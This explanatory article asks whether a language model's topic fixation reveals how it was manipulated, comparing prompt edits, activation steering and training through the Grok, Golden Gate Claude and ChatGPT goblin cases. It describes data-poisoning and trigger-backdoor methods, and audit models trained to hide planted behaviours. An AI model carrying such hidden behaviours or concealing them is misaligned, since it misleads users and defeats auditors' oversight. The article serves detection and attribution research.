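# Topic fixation as evidence of how a language model was manipulated

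## What topic fixation is and how a model can be made to fixate

A language model shows topic fixation when it repeatedly brings up one subject in response to prompts that do not call for it. Anthropic strengthened the Claude model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge and put the resulting demonstration version, Golden Gate Claude, online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought up violence against white South Africans in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the chatbot's instructions. Goblins and gremlins began appearing in ChatGPT's metaphors in late 2025, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced them to a side effect of ordinary training.

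These cases look rather alike to someone reading only the answers, but their causes have little in common. Anyone who notices such a pattern will want to know whether somebody tampered with the system and, if so, where. The pattern of intrusions may or may not be enough to tell.

### Measuring a fixation

One odd answer is weak evidence, since any model will mention a bridge now and then. An investigator can instead measure the off-topic mention rate, which is the share of answers to unrelated prompts that mention the subject, and compare it with the rate for a reference model. The reference model is a copy or close relative of the suspect model that the investigator believes to be unaltered.

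Suppose an investigator sends the same 1,000 prompts about cooking, tax and grammar to the suspect model and the reference model. The suspect model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in 260 answers (26%) and the reference model in 2 (0.2%), an excess of 25.8 percentage points. If the counts were 5 and 2 instead, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the investigator would need many more prompts to tell.

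Topic fixation is measured by counting the answers that mention the topic, so ten mentions in one answer count once. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study of planted brand names, used this rule to count what it called keyphrase occurrences. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for tampered training data, kept the rule and added a comparison with a clean model that had gone through the same training on untampered data. Such a model is about as good a reference as anyone can have. An outsider testing a commercial service may only have answers saved earlier from that service for comparison.

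### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In an example from a Stanford lecture (2025), the text so far is "So long and thanks for all", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, from "aardvark" onwards.

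A language model's input usually includes a system prompt before the user's question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a system prompt in its glossary of attacks on machine learning as application-specific instructions from the model's developer or the application's designer. Users seldom see these instructions, but the model conditions on them as it does on any other tokens.

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) present this as a stream at each token position, to which every layer adds its result. This running vector is called the residual stream. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer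 computes, and they stay the same while the model answers.

After the last layer the model gives each vocabulary item $w$ a raw score $z(w)$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)}}{\sum_v e^{z(v)}}$$

Because of the exponential, a modest push can cause a fixation. Suppose a word has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every step of a 200-token answer. If the steps are independent, about 0.2% of answers will contain it. Raising the word's score by 5 multiplies its odds by about 148. Its probability at each step is then still only roughly 1 in 700, but about 26% of answers will contain it. The invented bridge example uses these rates. In real models the steps are not independent, because a first mention makes later ones more likely.

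### Where each route acts

Here, a route is the way somebody made the change. One route is to edit the system prompt, which changes the model's input. An operator who adds a sentence about bridges to the hidden instructions changes the tokens that every later probability depends on, but the model itself works as before.

Activation steering leaves the text alone and changes the computation midway. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer and token position, steering replaces it with

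$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with the subject and $\alpha$ sets the strength. One way to find $v$, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes, is to run the model on contrasting positive and negative examples and average the differences between its internal states. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, took single features of this kind and boosted them on every generated token. With a "culinary terms" feature boosted, smaller models answered a question about organising closets by talking about food throughout. Engineers can also fix a feature at a chosen value instead of adding to it.

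Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answers more probable. The training data may be example answers to imitate, pairs of answers with one marked as better, or attempts scored by a reward signal. The resulting tendency persists after training without any extra text or vector.

| Route | What it changes | Weights altered? | Text added to the context? | What removes it |
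|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The input | No | Yes | Deleting the text |
| Activation steering | The residual stream during a run | No | No | Ceasing to add the vector |
| Training | The weights | Yes | No | Restoring earlier weights, or training again |

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) adds that a subject could enter a deployed service through retrieved documents that the system pastes into the context, rules that adjust the raw scores just before a token is chosen, and the settings of the sampling step.

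Routes can also be combined. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant behaviours in 56 models. For some of these, the first stage of training used documents describing how a fictitious model called PRISM-4 behaves. After this stage, the models showed the behaviour when a prompt told them to act as PRISM-4, so it depended on both the fine-tuned weights and the prompt. A later stage added chat examples of the behaviour and trained the models not to confess to it.

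### Why the usual labels overlap

People tend to list four ways to tamper with a model: an edited system prompt, steering, poisoned data, and fine-tuning with a hidden trigger. The first two are separate methods, but the last two can describe the same attack. "Poisoned data" describes what the model was trained on, "fine-tuning" describes the stage of training, and "hidden trigger" describes what sets off the behavior.

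Data poisoning refers to how the change got into the model. In NIST's definition, an adversary controls part of the training data. A backdoor is defined by when the behaviour appears. The model behaves as the attacker chose when a certain input, the trigger, is present, and otherwise looks normal. Fine-tuning refers to the process that altered the weights.

One of Fu and colleagues' experiments fits all three. They tampered with 3% of a dataset of paired answers, rewriting the preferred answer so that it mentioned Tesla and appending the words "What do you think?" to the user's question. Then they trained existing models on the mixture. For the model Qwen-1.5-14b, the share of answers naming Tesla rose 64.83 points above the clean model's when the question ended with those words. Without them it stayed within 0.55 points. The data were poisoned, the behaviour waited for a trigger, and the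 weights changed through fine-tuning. (The recipe is no guarantee. On Yi-1.5-9b the same attack added 0.41 points.)

The labels can also come apart:

- *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* poisoned fine-tuning data with answers mentioning McDonald's and used no trigger. The result was a fixation without a backdoor.
- Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors while training models from scratch, with no fine-tuning involved. The planted behaviour was gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 250 documents sufficed for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.
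- An attacker who controls the training procedure can change the procedure itself, for instance the quantity it minimises, and need not touch the data. NIST calls this model poisoning.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampered data, while others include tampered training procedures. The review's own scheme covers attacks with no visible trigger by treating "change nothing" as the trigger. This is mathematically tidy but doesn't help an investigator who wants to know whether a trigger exists. Below, "training" refers to the route of manipulation, and data poisoning and backdoors are particular ways of using it.

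### Detection, attribution and access

Detection means establishing that a system behaves differently from its reference, and attribution means establishing what caused the difference. In the invented bridge example, 260 answers against 2 is enough for detection but not for attribution because, as Camargo argues, different weights, a hidden instruction or an intervention on the activations could each produce the same shift.

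Correctly tracing a fixation to training doesn't show whether anyone intended it. No attacker caused OpenAI's models to fixate on goblins. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality happened to score metaphors with creatures more highly, and the habit spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. Accidental fixation is a serious alternative explanation whenever manipulation is suspected, because every commercial model goes through a great deal of ordinary training and presumably few are sabotaged.

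How much an investigator can find out depends partly on access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all that a member of the public has. White-box access adds the weights and activations. Some services blur the boundary a little by letting the user write the first words of the model's reply or by reporting token probabilities, both of which reveal more than a chat window does. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator both kinds of tools and tested it on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known odd behaviour so that researchers can check whether a method finds it. The investigator did best with black-box tools that generated many varied prompts, so white-box access is not automatically an advantage. However, its task was to name the hidden behaviour, not to determine how the model acquired it.

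### What an observer can compare

Six observable properties of a fixation come up repeatedly in the evidence and might indicate its origin: how quickly it starts, how far it spreads to unrelated prompts, whether it depends on a trigger, the model's stance, its fluency, and whether it corrects itself.

The onset of a fixation is the easiest sign to notice, but it is also easy to misread. An operator can edit a prompt or switch on a steering vector between one request and the next. Training takes longer, but users see its result only when the operator swaps in the new weights, so a trained fixation can also seem to appear overnight. A gradual rise across several releases, as with the goblins, is harder to explain by a single prompt edit.

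A fixation's spread is the range of unrelated prompts that bring up the subject. The model poisoned with McDonald's had a wide spread. It proposed a themed dinner party, suggested a cologne smelling of Egg McMuffin and bacon, and put the chain first in a list of famous Swedish companies. Among the AuditBench behaviours, which are not all fixations, flattery shows up in many answers, while a secret geopolitical loyalty may surface only in particular contexts. Measuring spread requires varied prompts and care in deciding which are unrelated to the subject. To avoid related subjects, McKenzie and colleagues excluded any feature that a prompt already activated without steering.

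To test for a trigger, an investigator compares the mention rate with and without the suspected phrase. Souly and colleagues also test a phrase similar to the trigger, which shows how exact the match must be. But the investigator has to guess the trigger phrase first. Anyone testing the Tesla model on ordinary questions would have seen that half-point difference and stopped investigating. Finding a trigger also doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since a conditional instruction in the system prompt ("if the user asks for an opinion, mention Tesla") can produce the same behavior.

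The mention rate doesn't measure stance, which is the attitude a model expresses toward the topic. When asked for an unpopular opinion, the McDonald's model said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain. This answer counted as a success even though the attack simulated an advertiser. An investigator should therefore record separately whether the answers only name the topic or also push one view of it.

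The routes seem to differ in how much they harm fluency, which researchers often measure by perplexity. Perplexity is low when another language model predicts the text well. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence against about 88 for prompted ones, and steered models often strayed from the user's question. Poisoning did far less damage in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, where poisoning a tenth of the training examples raised the largest model's perplexity from 2.55 to 2.78. But strength matters as much as route. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak boosts had little effect and strong ones produced incoherent text, so a carefully tuned steering vector might leave the prose intact.

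Self-correction is the oddest of the six. While boosting a feature for body positions, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. Restarts that improved the answer occurred in 3.8% of that model's steered responses and in under 1% for four smaller models. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials. But in a control experiment, an unsteered model given an answer that had already wandered off topic corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. Off-topic text seems to be enough to prompt a restart, whatever caused it, so a fixation from a prompt or from training might also produce restarts.

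## Three public cases whose cause was later disclosed

In three public cases, a company has disclosed why its model became fixated on a topic. xAI blamed a prompt edit for Grok's fixation, Anthropic produced Golden Gate Claude's by steering, and OpenAI traced ChatGPT's fixation on goblins to training, so there is one example of each route. With Grok and ChatGPT, outsiders saw the answers first and had to guess the cause, so their guesses are a small test of how well the cause can be inferred from the answers.

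### Grok, May 2025

Grok replies to people who tag it on X, the social network xAI owns. On 13 May 2025 Elon Musk, xAI's founder, shared a video of white crosses along a South African street. The person who had posted the video wrote that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer, and users asked Grok whether this was true. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Grok answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race.

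At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, somebody changed Grok's prompt, though xAI disclosed this only later. During the day Grok began to bring up "white genocide", the unfounded claim of a campaign to exterminate white South Africans, in replies about baseball, cartoons and television. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting the pattern first. CNBC then got similar replies from several accounts, according to NBC News' *Musk's xAI says Grok's 'white genocide' posts resulted from an unauthorized change* (2025). The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

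Many of the answers began on topic. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered the question and then, without any transition, added a paragraph about South Africa. Another user asked it to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so, advising players to drop their weapons and build a base together, and then turned to attacks on farms. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) quotes both answers.

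Other answers did not address the question. A user who asked Grok to check facts about the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer got only an account of the South African dispute, as Thompson (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok apologised and then, according to The Decoder, immediately returned to the subject of South Africa.

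Grok often disputed the claim it kept raising. In the HBO answer, it added that courts and experts attributed the farm attacks to general crime, and in the Scherzer answer, it cited a 2025 South African ruling that had called the narrative "imagined". This conflict isn't enough to show that a hidden instruction was at odds with the model's training, because steering can produce a similar one. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that when Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for slurs, Claude alternated between using slurs and saying how horrible this was.

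Outsiders quickly began guessing at the cause. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. In Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025), she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear more often than intended. The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025) reports her reason, which was that Grok kept making nearly identical points, while chatbot output usually varies a great deal.

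An added instruction would explain why the answers were so similar, since they would all depend on the same text. But Grok may already have learned to mention farm attacks, the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" and the court ruling when discussing white genocide. Golbeck would have needed its older answers to direct questions about the subject to tell these explanations apart.

The investor Paul Graham thought the outbursts looked like the buggy behaviour that follows "a recently applied patch". Thompson was more cautious and wrote that the cause could be the system prompt, later training or a hallucination.

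The most detailed reasoning came from two computer scientists, Matthew Guzdial and Mark Riedl, in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Both pointed to the system prompt. Guzdial thought somebody was adding text about South Africa to whatever users wrote. He argued that a subtler change to Grok's weights would affect only its answers to relevant questions, would not make it ignore questions, and would have taken much longer than this hasty job. Between them, he and Riedl also named two alternatives: overfitted fine-tuning, where a model learns a narrow set of examples so strongly that it repeats them out of place, and steering of the kind behind Golden Gate Claude.

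xAI gave its explanation late on 15 May. An "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, and xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The statement did not name the person. Nor did it explain why an instruction about one political topic had affected questions about baseball.

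If xAI's account is true, Guzdial and Riedl were right about how Grok was manipulated. The account is plausible partly because xAI had blamed an earlier prompt edit for a similar incident in February, when Grok briefly stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. But that episode also suggests that the prompt was not the only control. In April tests, Grok still did not repeat its old criticism of the two men, although xAI had removed the edit and said the prompt had not changed since. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also adjusting output probabilities or fine-tuning the model. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls.

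It is also unclear how much of Grok's behaviour the May edit affected. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect, since Grok had reportedly been instructed to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. As of 19 May, xAI had not said whether the two were connected. The evidence for that instruction is weak because it comes from a prompt that Grok itself recited.

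### Golden Gate Claude, May 2024

A year earlier, visitors to Anthropic's site could talk to a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison describes asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". His request for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe produced instructions to pour the chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and a closing assurance that pedestrians could still walk across.

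Grok usually finished one subject before beginning another, so a reader could have cut the second paragraph of its HBO answer and kept a decent answer. In the pretzel recipe, the bridge replaced objects in the task itself, so cutting the references to it would not leave a usable recipe. This difference may help identify steering, but there is only one case of each, and the strength of the intervention could matter as much as its type.

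The amplified feature also changed how the model described itself. Claude would normally say that it had no physical form, but Anthropic reported that with the feature turned up, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The model did not always claim to be the bridge. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a conversation saved by a user (riceissa, 2024), the demonstration model introduced itself as an AI without a physical form that was fascinated by the bridge, and denied being obsessed with it.

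The same user proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten responses. The model agreed and lost almost immediately. On a later attempt, it withheld its location but gave hints about a "bright orange color" and "churning fog". On the next attempt, it named the bridge. A direct request did not stop the fixation, at least in this conversation.

Anthropic told visitors that they were talking to an experimental model built to demonstrate a research technique, so nobody had to infer the cause. It also ruled out two of the other routes, saying that engineers had neither added a system prompt telling Claude to play a bridge nor fine-tuned it on extra data.

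Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe the technique in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. To check that this feature affected what the model wrote, they "clamped" it, or held it at a chosen value.

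Suppose the feature's direction in the residual stream is $d$, its natural activation on the current text is $f(x)$, and the engineers want it to be $c$. Clamping then changes the residual stream $x$ to

$$x' = x + (c - f(x))\,d$$

A question about pretzels doesn't concern bridges, so $f(x)$ is zero or close to it and the model gets nearly the full push $c\,d$. This is why the model brings up the bridge on so many unrelated topics. In the paper's example, $c$ was ten times the feature's maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

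Steering a model toward one subject can also bring up related ones. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. When they clamped a separate feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Anthropic also found features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square close to the bridge feature. The fog in the saved conversation might come from such neighbouring features, or it might appear because people who write about the Golden Gate Bridge tend to write about fog.

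### ChatGPT's goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

The third fixation was much milder. Users of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Months later, people using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it called software bugs "goblins" and "gremlins". According to Futurism's *Creature Feature*, one user reported the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" in a message about a bug fix, and another posted a conversation that mentioned goblins nearly a dozen times.

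Outsiders inferred the fixation before they knew its cause. On 28 April 2026, after reports that Codex had been instructed not to mention goblins, the researcher Ethan Mollick reasoned that the model would "otherwise mention goblins a lot". Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* quotes his post. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes the speculation until OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

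OpenAI's own investigation had begun in November. While checking complaints about the model's verbal tics, the company added "goblin" and "gremlin" to the list because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them. ChatGPT was now using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more often. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

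After GPT-5.4 the numbers rose again, and this time the investigators had a lead. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". From these two figures it is possible to work out how much denser the goblins were there. Nerdy responses had 66.7/2.5, or about 26.7, times the average number of mentions per response, and all other responses had 33.3/97.5, or about 0.34 times the average:

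$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response without that personality. This ratio is based on total mentions, so a few responses with many mentions would raise it. Some of the difference could also come from what users ask, since people who pick a nerdy personality may well ask more about fantasy games.

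An investigator with only these figures could easily have blamed the system prompt, because the goblins clustered where the Nerdy setting's prompt was present. The parts of that prompt that OpenAI published call for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world, but they don't mention creatures. OpenAI considered the prompt a partial explanation and suspected that something in training was amplifying the habit, because mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next.

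OpenAI then audited the reward signals, which score each of the model's many attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the attempts containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing attempts at the same task is a good design because it rules out differences in who asks for what as an explanation. It doesn't quite show that the reward favoured goblins themselves, since an attempt that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured those. If goblins turn up in well-rewarded answers, training makes them more likely whether or not they caused the high reward.

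The goblin mentions outside the Nerdy setting still needed an explanation, because OpenAI had not applied the reward there. The investigators tracked mention rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions doubled with the prompt, for example, they also roughly doubled without it, from a much lower starting point.

Adding a constant to a rare word's raw score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every context. So if training had raised the score of "goblin" by a similar amount in all contexts, the result would look like what OpenAI saw. OpenAI describes the pattern as transfer from the Nerdy training but doesn't claim to know the mechanism in that detail.

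OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which had goblins in them, and the model learned to produce more. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. This taught the habit again, with no need for the original reward. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and the investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

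The loop is the least certain part of the account. Finding goblins in the data shows that the loop could operate but not how much it contributed, and OpenAI reports no comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without those examples. Later events do support it. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting and had started training before anyone found the cause, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy prompt.

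A system prompt brought out the model's habit of mentioning goblins, but the habit was in the weights, and it carried over into a model that had never been offered with that prompt. An outside tester who saw the mentions decline when OpenAI withdrew the prompt could have mistaken the decline for experimental proof that the prompt was responsible. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

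### Testing Guzdial's reasoning

Guzdial gave three reasons for blaming Grok's prompt. We can use the other two cases to check whether his reasons distinguish a prompt edit from other possible causes.

| Sign | Grok (prompt) | Golden Gate Claude (steering) | ChatGPT's goblins (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the question | In some answers | Misread questions, by one user's account | Not reported |
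| Appears in unrelated answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly as metaphors |
| Begins abruptly | Yes | Yes, when Anthropic opened the demonstration | No, it grew over several releases |

The weakest reason is the premise that a change to the weights would affect only relevant questions. OpenAI changed the weights using a reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. The poisoned model that recommended a cologne smelling of Egg McMuffin is another counterexample, even though its training had planted a specific subject.

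In Guzdial's defence, he was talking about a subtle change aimed at one political topic, and the goblin case is somewhat different. A metaphor can go into almost any answer, so a habit of using creature metaphors could show up almost anywhere. A model trained to hold a view on South African farms, however, might well express it only in conversations about South Africa. This would depend on how the trainers chose their examples, and an observer who sees a fixation everywhere can't rule out that they chose badly. Overfitted fine-tuning, one of the alternatives in the 404 Media article, would be such a case.

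Ignoring the question is a somewhat better sign, but it doesn't rule out steering. Mowshowitz quotes a user who complained that Golden Gate Claude was "actually misreading questions" and wished for a slider to turn the feature down. The sign also fits Grok only partly, because Grok ignored some questions but addressed many others before changing the subject. Both kinds of answer came from the same edit on the same day, which suggests that an observer with a few screenshots could get either impression.

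Speed is the best of the three. Grok's fixation came and went within about a day, while the goblin mentions built up over months. But steering and new weights can change a model's output just as abruptly. On 25 September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version under the same name, as Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*.

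The prompt was the best guess mostly because changing it takes so little effort. Anyone with access can edit a prompt in minutes, whereas to build Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic first had to find the model's internal representation of the bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* calls this "a much more involved process". A prompt edit had also made xAI's chatbot misbehave three months earlier. Nobody could have learned these facts about xAI and engineering from the chatbot's answers. Guzdial reached the right conclusion, but the subject's appearance in answers to unrelated questions did little to support it.

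### How far three cases go

The goblin case can count against Guzdial's premise on its own, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. But the three cases can't support a new rule, because each route has only one example and the examples differ in nearly everything else: the company, the model, the subject, how strong the push was, and whether anyone wanted the result. If Grok's intrusions came in separate paragraphs and Golden Gate Claude's did not, the cause could be the route or any of these other differences.

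The causes are also not equally certain. Anthropic made its change on purpose and described it in advance. OpenAI published numbers from its own traffic and training runs. xAI published only a short statement, which outsiders largely have to trust.

User reports can't fill the gap. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed public complaints about the writing habits of eight developers' models, point out that such reports can't show how often a habit occurs, because nobody counts the ordinary answers that people did not post. They also conclude that users' accounts cannot isolate what happened in training. In the goblin case, for example, calculating the figure of 78 required the total number of responses in each setting, and the reward audit required the rewards. Only OpenAI had this data.

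All three cases are also known because they were hard to miss. Grok raised an inflammatory subject in public replies, Anthropic publicized its model's fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge, and "goblin" is a funny, memorable word. If a model recommended one brand of running shoe slightly too often, users would probably not post screenshots, and its operator would have no reason to explain it. Platformer expected later interventions to be subtler and more relevant to the conversation than Grok's. Even in the goblin case, OpenAI's list in November included the word only because a safety researcher had seen it a few times and asked to add it.

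## Whether outputs alone can identify the cause

The people who guessed at the cause of Grok's fixation had little more than screenshots as evidence. More answers would have helped them measure the fixation, but perhaps not explain it. Camargo proves that two systems can work differently inside yet have exactly the same probability of giving each possible answer, so no number of answers would tell them apart.

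### The proof

Suppose a model gives each possible next token $w$ the probability $P(w)$, and an operator would like users to see some other distribution $Q(w)$. The operator can get from one to the other without touching the weights, by adding this amount to each token's raw score:

$$s(w) = \log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

The model exponentiates its raw scores to get probabilities, so adding a logarithm to a score multiplies the probability:

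$$P(w)\,e^{s(w)} = P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

The results already sum to 1, so the final normalisation changes nothing. This works only if $Q$ excludes every token that $P$ rules out, because multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero. The condition usually holds because an exponential is never exactly zero, although some services cut off the least likely tokens before choosing one.

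A second operator could instead train a model to produce $Q$ directly, without changing its scores at runtime. Users of the two services would see identical behaviour, even though the first service applies a rule at runtime and the second uses different weights.

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "bridge" and "road", and the operator wants to raise the probability of "bridge" from 0.01 to 0.40.

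| Token | $P$ | Added to the score | Effect on the probability | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.01 | +3.69 | × 40 | 0.40 |
| road | 0.99 | −0.50 | × 0.606 | 0.60 |

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 4.19 to "bridge" and nothing to "road" would have the same effect. A retrained model that gives "bridge" a probability of 0.40 would also produce the word about 400 times in 1,000 attempts, so even a million attempts would not show whether the cause was retraining or a score adjustment.

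The argument also applies to whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An operator who recalculates $s(w)$ at every step, for every prompt, therefore reproduces the other model's answers. Comparing the systems with a reference model doesn't distinguish them, because both differ from it in the same way.

### Real interventions are more limited

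Camargo's operator can set every token's score separately at every step, but they need to know $Q$ to do it, which in practice might mean running the second model alongside the first. None of the three routes gives comparable control. A system prompt is a piece of text, a steering vector is a single list of a few thousand numbers that is usually the same for every request, and a short fine-tuning run moves the weights only a small distance from where they started. Each route can produce only some distributions, and they may not all produce the same ones.

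The proof covers only adjustments to the scores, and Camargo extends the conclusion to prompts and steering without a formal argument. Camargo also accepts that the problem can be much easier if a service gives investigators more information, such as token probabilities or open weights.

Token probabilities are useful because a model's design restricts them. In its last step, a transformer multiplies a vector of $d$ numbers by an output matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated that $d$ was about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, while such a model has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores it can produce therefore lies in a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space. Arbitrarily edited scores would usually fall outside any such slice,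 so no ordinary model of that size could have produced them with its weights alone.

The slice depends only on the output matrix, so an outsider can use it as a partial test. If the slice changes, somebody has trained that matrix. If the probabilities change but the slice doesn't, Finlayson and colleagues infer that the operator changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned the model without altering the output matrix. They don't discuss steering, but adding a vector at a middle layer also leaves the matrix unchanged, so an unchanged slice should be compatible with steering as well as with a hidden prompt or fine-tuning.

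A change in the slice is informative but easy to overinterpret, since a company might update its weights and edit its prompt in the same week. Such tests are extremely sensitive. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed that an investigator needs only the order of the tokens by probability, not the probabilities themselves. They took 100 full rankings from a small model and then trained it for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings. Routine maintenance would therefore trigger the test as easily as sabotage would. They also note that commercial services now rarely reveal token probabilities, and most users see only text.

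### Patterns that a limited intervention might leave

The limits on each route might also show up in the text itself. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various things that a narcissist or a psychopath might say. They varied both the steering strength $m$ and the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, and found that a simple formula predicted how often the model answered in character:

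$$\text{log odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial inclination, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on data held back from the fitting.

In this formula, steering adds the same amount to the log odds for every input. If the same rule held for the word "bridge", steering that raised its probability from 0.01 to 0.40 would multiply its odds by 66 in every context. Its probability would rise from 0.001 to about 0.06 in one context and from 0.10 to 0.88 in another. A system prompt that told the model to mention bridges only when discussing travel would instead raise the odds mainly in discussions of travel.

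Steering isn't the only method that can push a model uniformly toward a topic. OpenAI's goblin training seems to have had a similar effect, with and without the Nerdy prompt. A system prompt instruction to mention bridges everywhere might also produce similar outputs.

The formula also adds the effects of prompting and steering together, so at any one setting, enough examples in the prompt can replace a given amount of steering. An investigator would have to see how the behaviour changes as the prompt changes to tell the two apart. Even then, the formula may not apply, because Bigelow and colleagues found that it broke down when they steered too strongly and that steering had no clear effect on some models.

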